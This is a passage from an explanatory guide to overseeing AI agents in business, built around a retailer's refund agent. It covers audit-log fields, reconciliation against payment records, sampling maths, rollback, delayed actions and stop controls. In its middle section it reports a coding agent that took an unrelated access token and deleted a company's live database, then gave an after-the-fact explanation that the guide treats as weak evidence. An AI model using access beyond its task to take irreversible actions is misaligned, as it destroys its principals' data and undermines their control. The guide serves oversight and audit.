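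In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini (2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*) had GPT-4.1 make 5,400 simulated decisions about how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university. The model's dated identifier was the same both times, but its pattern of bias differed significantly. It gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more in the first test and €12,966 more in the second. The direction of the bias stayed the same. Investment decisions are very different from refunds, but a company that had relied on the first measurement would have been using an outdated figure. Of the four models in the original test, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The providers' promised notice periods ranged from nothing to six months.

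The retailer can treat a new model as a high-risk change that somebody else requested. Four precautions would help:

- **Choose the model explicitly.** Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script* explains that agents use the default chosen for the whole company unless the script names another. Naming one stops a change to that default from affecting the refund agent.
- **Test early.** Microsoft offers a preview environment that receives platform updates weeks before production. The retailer can run its fixed requests there on a schedule.
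- **Keep testing between releases.** *AI Assurance* (2026) argues that ordinary monitoring of errors and delays misses a model that is slightly wrong across many conversations. A nightly run of the fixed requests could find this.
- **Change one thing at a time.** The same paper considers a simultaneous change of model and prompt the riskiest kind. If the agent starts overpaying after both, staff can't easily tell which one caused it.

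*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) goes further and proposes automatically blocking a model update until it passes the company's tests. This works only where the company can keep using the old model. If the platform switches models on a fixed date, the retailer can instead lower its automatic refund limit from $200 to $50 on that date, because the $200 limit was based on the old model's error rate. It can raise the limit again after the new model has made enough correct refunds.

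### How much review an edit needs

The full procedure for the refund limit might take a week. During that week, supervisors review 280 refunds that the new limit would have let through, at a cost of $560. If those refunds average $100 and the agent gets 1 percent wrong, the reviews prevent about $170 in losses, so the delay costs the retailer about $390. That is about the same as two wrong $200 refunds, and a reasonable price for finding a fault before release.

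The same week would be far too long for correcting a shop's opening hours, because customers would arrive when the shop was closed. Heavy review of trivial edits could also lead reviewers to approve changes without thinking, as it can with refunds. Cross recommends effort in proportion to risk.

The difficulty is recognising a low-risk edit, since a single verb may change what the agent does. The retailer should classify an edit by the part of the configuration it affects and what the agent can do there, and ignore how small the edit looks:

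| Class | Examples | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Opening hours or a spelling mistake in approved text | Automatic tests; a colleague checks a sample of edits later |
| Medium | Instructions or descriptions in a topic that can only read records | Automatic tests and one reviewer |
| High | Anything in a topic with write actions; any limit, filter, permission or model | The full procedure |

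Under this scheme, a new greeting in the refunds topic counts as high-risk, which will frustrate the person who writes it. The retailer could shorten the review when outcomes on the fixed requests differ no more between the old and new versions than between two runs of the old version. It shouldn't skip the tests, which take little effort to run once they're built.

Small edits can also add up. Twenty rewordings in a quarter might each change too few outcomes for anyone to object, but together make the agent noticeably more generous. Comparing each version only with the one before would miss this, so every few months the retailer should also test the live agent against the version that last had a full review.

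## Recording, checking and reversing what the agent did

Some wrong changes will get past every check. The retailer then has to find them, work out what caused them and undo what it can, so it needs a good record of each change the agent made.

### What a log entry needs

A log may show that an agent called the refund action but omit the amount or the reason. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. For example, if the retailer's log lacks the delivery date, nobody can use it to tell whether a refund met the 30-day limit. The paper adds that logs often omit retries and approvals. If the agent proposes £300, the rule check blocks it and the agent then proposes £30, a log that holds only the second proposal hides the agent's mistake.

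Here is a full entry for the £30 lamp refund that needed a supervisor's approval:

| Question | Entry | Which system writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which request was it? | Request 58213 | Platform |
| Who asked? | Customer 20817, verified at 14:02 | Verification code |
| Which agent acted? | Customer-service agent, configuration 41, with the model's name and version | Platform |
| Under which identity? | The agent's own account | Order system |
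| What did it propose? | Refund £30 on order 77140, "arrived scratched"; no earlier attempts | Platform |
| Which rule applied? | Refund rules, version 12: rule 3 returned PROMPT | Rule check |
| Who approved it? | Supervisor 14, at 14:31, with a copy of the card he saw | Approval system |
| What changed? | Refunds on the order, £0 to £30; customer's 30-day total, £85 to £115 | Order system |
| What left the company? | £30, at 14:32, with a payment reference | Payment provider |

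*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' logs, proposes keeping a copy of the approval card in the log entry. An investigator can use the copy to tell whether the supervisor could have spotted a mistake. If one agent passes work to another, the entry should also name the agent that asked and the authority it passed on.

Every system should store the same request number. Without it, staff have to match records by time and amount, which fails when two customers receive £30 in the same minute.

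The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these records. Surapani and colleagues note that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. One method adds to each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action first and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for a customer to notice.

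The log also contains personal data, so the retailer should limit who can read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests a separate view for each kind of reader. An auditor would see the policy and model versions, while a customer would see only the action that affected her, the reason given and how to contest it.

### What the platforms record

The platforms' standard logs cover only part of this entry. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot products, including agents built in Copilot Studio, can include the agent, its version, the model and each resource the agent read, created or modified. But the common fields Microsoft lists don't include the values before and after a change.

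Salesforce can keep those values in the record's field history, but only for 20 fields on each type of record, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Field Audit Trail*. Staff can see the history on screen for 18 months and retrieve it through the programming interface for 24. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, adds that for some types of field the history shows who made a change and when, but not the values. Because of the 20-field limit, the retailer should choose amounts, addresses and dates first.

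Salesforce also offers a trace of each step behind an agent's action, as Scott (2026) explains in *Agent Platform Tracing*. An administrator has to turn tracing on, and it doesn't cover earlier activity, so the retailer should do this before the agent goes live. In Scott's sample trace, one step's name suggests that it created an account record, but the details show that it only searched for one and found nothing. An investigator should therefore rely on a step's recorded effect rather than its name.

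### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. Willing (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. The token gave it full control of PocketOS's data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database.

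When people arrived to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Its founder, Jer Crane, spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway had other backups off-site. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, so most of it had probably passed before the two spoke. The retailer should ask its suppliers in advance what backups they keep and whom to call, and practise a restore.

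### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, quotes it as saying that it had acted to "fix" the credential problem and should have asked first.

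A model writes an apparent confession like this after the event, from the text available to it. That text usually includes the commands it ran, so the model can describe them fairly well, but it doesn't include the computation that led the model to choose them. The model can therefore give a plausible reason that isn't the real one, and a question from an angry customer makes an apology more likely.

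Railway provided the details that led to a remedy. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab identifies a token with far more access than the work required and an old route into Railway's software that deleted data immediately.

Designers disagree about whether to log the reasoning a model produces before it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends keeping it, including plans that the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* records the proposed action but not the reasoning. The retailer could keep the reasoning to help staff decide what to investigate, but it should look for proof elsewhere. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the customer asked for a refund, staff can check her message.

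Salesforce's own sales agent makes this kind of check easier because it links each recommendation to the line in an email or call transcript that supports it (Gong, Shu and Joshi, *How an AI CRM System Generated 1M+ Recommendations While Maintaining Data Integrity*).

### Comparing the log with an independent record

A tamper-proof log can still be missing refunds that nobody recorded. The retailer can find them by comparing the agent's log with the payment provider's list of refunds, which the agent doesn't write.

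Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends checking the agent's log against the payment records in both directions. A payment without a log entry means money left by a route the log doesn't cover. A log entry without a payment may mean the agent told a customer to expect money that was never sent. Staff should match individual refunds rather than compare totals, because one error of each kind would leave the two lists with equal counts.

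The retailer should compare approvals as well. In an example Zhao constructed, a firm says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, and the mail system shows that it was sent. But the server that issues approvals has no record of approving it, so the firm's statement is false.

A match shows that the agent's log is accurate, not that the refund was right. The £20 refund to the customer who only asked about her parcel would appear in both lists. The payment provider's list also misses anything that doesn't go through the provider, such as store credit.

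### Checking a sample

To find refunds that are recorded correctly but wrong, someone has to look at the cases themselves. If a share p of changes is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one wrong change is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the agent's changes are wrong, a random sample of 100 changes has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one error, so more than a third of such samples would contain none.

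If checkers catch only 60 percent of the errors they see, they find errors as if the rate were 0.6 percent:

| Sample size | 1% wrong, checker catches all | 1% wrong, checker catches 60% | 0.1% wrong, checker catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 84% | 26% |

If the retailer checks 20 of its 400 daily refunds, it takes five days to check 100. In that time, a 1 percent error rate would produce about 20 wrong refunds.

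The sample has to be random if the retailer wants to estimate the error rate. Staff can also check the refunds that look riskiest, such as those just under a limit, but they should count these separately because errors are probably more common among them.

### Alerts on unusual changes

Software can check every change for patterns that a small sample would miss. If 400 refunds a day is normal and customers request them independently, the total should exceed 460 by chance less than once a year. Refund requests rise after Christmas and after a faulty batch of kettles, so the retailer should compare each day with similar days. It also needs an alert on the average refund amount, because a fault that doubles the amount of every refund leaves the number of refunds unchanged.

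Alerts on fields can be stricter. The customer-service agent never needs to change a price, so a single attempt should alert someone immediately, even if the agent's permissions block the change. Such an attempt usually means the model has gone wrong or someone has edited the configuration.

Each alert needs a named person to receive it and a decision about what that person may do. If an alert arrives at 2 am and nobody reads it until 9, it can't help anyone prevent damage during those seven hours.

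### Reversing different kinds of change

Restoring an old value can erase a change somebody made after the agent's. Suppose the agent wrongly moves a delivery from Tuesday to Friday, and a clerk later moves it to Monday at the customer's request. Restoring Tuesday would discard the date the customer asked for.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased later work in all eight tests where someone had edited the file after the agent. A more careful method, which restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since, preserved the later work every time but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. In a database, they restored the old value only if the record still held the value the agent had written. The retailer's code could do the same, changing the date back to Tuesday if it is still Friday and otherwise asking a member of staff.

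For accounting entries, though, staff should correct a mistake by adding new entries and keeping the wrong one. If the agent records a £1,200 supplier bill as £12,000, staff should post one entry that cancels the £12,000 and another for £1,200. Deleting the wrong entry and posting the correct one would give the same balance, but it would remove the evidence of the mistake. Any report that had already used the £12,000 would then contain a figure with no matching entry in the accounts.

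A correcting entry doesn't bring back money. The retailer can cancel a payment that is still in its queue. Once the payment has gone, the retailer usually has to ask for it back, and the recipient may have spent it or may refuse to return it, as some of Revlon's lenders did. If a customer was refunded £390 for a £39 kettle, it makes sense to ask her to return the extra £351, but it probably doesn't make sense to chase her for £5 of postage.

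The retailer cannot undo a sent message, so it should send a correction to everyone on the log's recipient list and state plainly what was wrong. If the message made a promise, the retailer may have to keep it.

A company's platform may not be able to record, check and reverse everything an agent does. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it examined, and that even fewer systems could undo outside effects such as payments.

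### When later work depends on the mistake

Gong and colleagues warn that errors in sales records spread to dashboards and other systems. The same happens with the wrong delivery date, and the repair grows with time:

| When staff notice | What they have to put right |
|---|---|
| Within a minute | The date |
| After an hour | The date and the email that told the customer about it |
| That evening | The above, plus the warehouse schedule and the courier booking |
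| After a failed delivery | The date of a second delivery, its cost and the customer's complaint |

Some systems prepare for this by pairing each step with a compensating action that offsets it. If the task fails, they run these actions in reverse order, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. Here, the retailer would cancel the courier before changing the warehouse schedule and the date. The email is an exception, because staff should write to the customer again only when they know the new date. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the courier has already left.

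To correct an error, staff first have to know which later steps used the wrong value. *Always-On Agents* points out that a company can identify the decisions it needs to repair only if its systems recorded what each decision relied on. If the agent reads a wrong stock figure and makes 30 delivery promises from it, the log should link all 30 to that figure.

### Waiting before the change takes effect

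A delay gives staff time to cancel an action before it becomes hard to undo. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the route that the PocketOS agent used had no delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and now delays the deletion of backups too. According to Abdelwahab, the software calculates a deletion time and marks the volume, but leaves the data in place until then.

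The retailer could hold refunds for four hours before sending them. Suppose it makes 40 refunds an hour, and at 9 am a fault starts doubling the amount of each one. By the time an alert reaches a supervisor at 11 am, the agent has approved 80 refunds, for a total of £3,120 too much, but none of that money has been sent. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days.

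Delays are less suitable for urgent changes, such as a new address an hour before the courier collects. They also achieve nothing unless a person or program checks the queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks their combined result before releasing them. This check could catch a confidential price that the agent read in one step and put in an email in a later one.

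### Stopping the agent

The right way to stop an agent depends on what it is doing. Anthony (2026) interviewed Bhakti Pitre, a ServiceNow vice president, for *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*. Pitre says an agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation, but one that is allowed to give 10 percent discounts and has started giving 100 percent needs to be shut down immediately. She adds that a company should know which business processes depend on the agent before intervening.

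ServiceNow announced controls for this in October 2026, as part of a product called AI Passport. According to Gillin (2026), in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*, a company can respond in three ways:

- **Pause** the agent by cancelling its current sessions.
- **Restrict** it to approved tools and systems.
- **Deactivate** it by withdrawing its credentials.

Anyone who restores the agent has to record why. ServiceNow designed the product to cover other vendors' agents too, and Nvidia is linking it to the software agents run in.

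On any platform, the retailer can also disable the agent's account in the order system, which works even if the agent's software is faulty. This doesn't work for an agent that uses employees' permissions, because disabling those accounts would stop the employees too. An administrator has to turn off such an agent or its actions instead.

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop work it has already started. Delayed refunds may still go out, and supervisors may still approve requests the agent made while it was faulty. The stop procedure should freeze both the refund queue and the approval queue.

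It can also interrupt a task halfway. Suppose the agent has paid for the cracked kettle but hasn't yet closed the return case. If it restarts from an earlier saved point, it may have no record of the payment and pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a restored agent may also word its request slightly differently, so that the receiving system treats it as new. A key that blocks exact repeats might not stop the second payment.

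*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes returning the agent to a saved point and running a compensating action for each completed step, but calls this the most demanding kind of intervention to support. For a few dozen refunds, the retailer's staff can more simply list the unfinished tasks, check with the payment provider which refunds went out, and finish or reverse each task by hand before restarting the agent.
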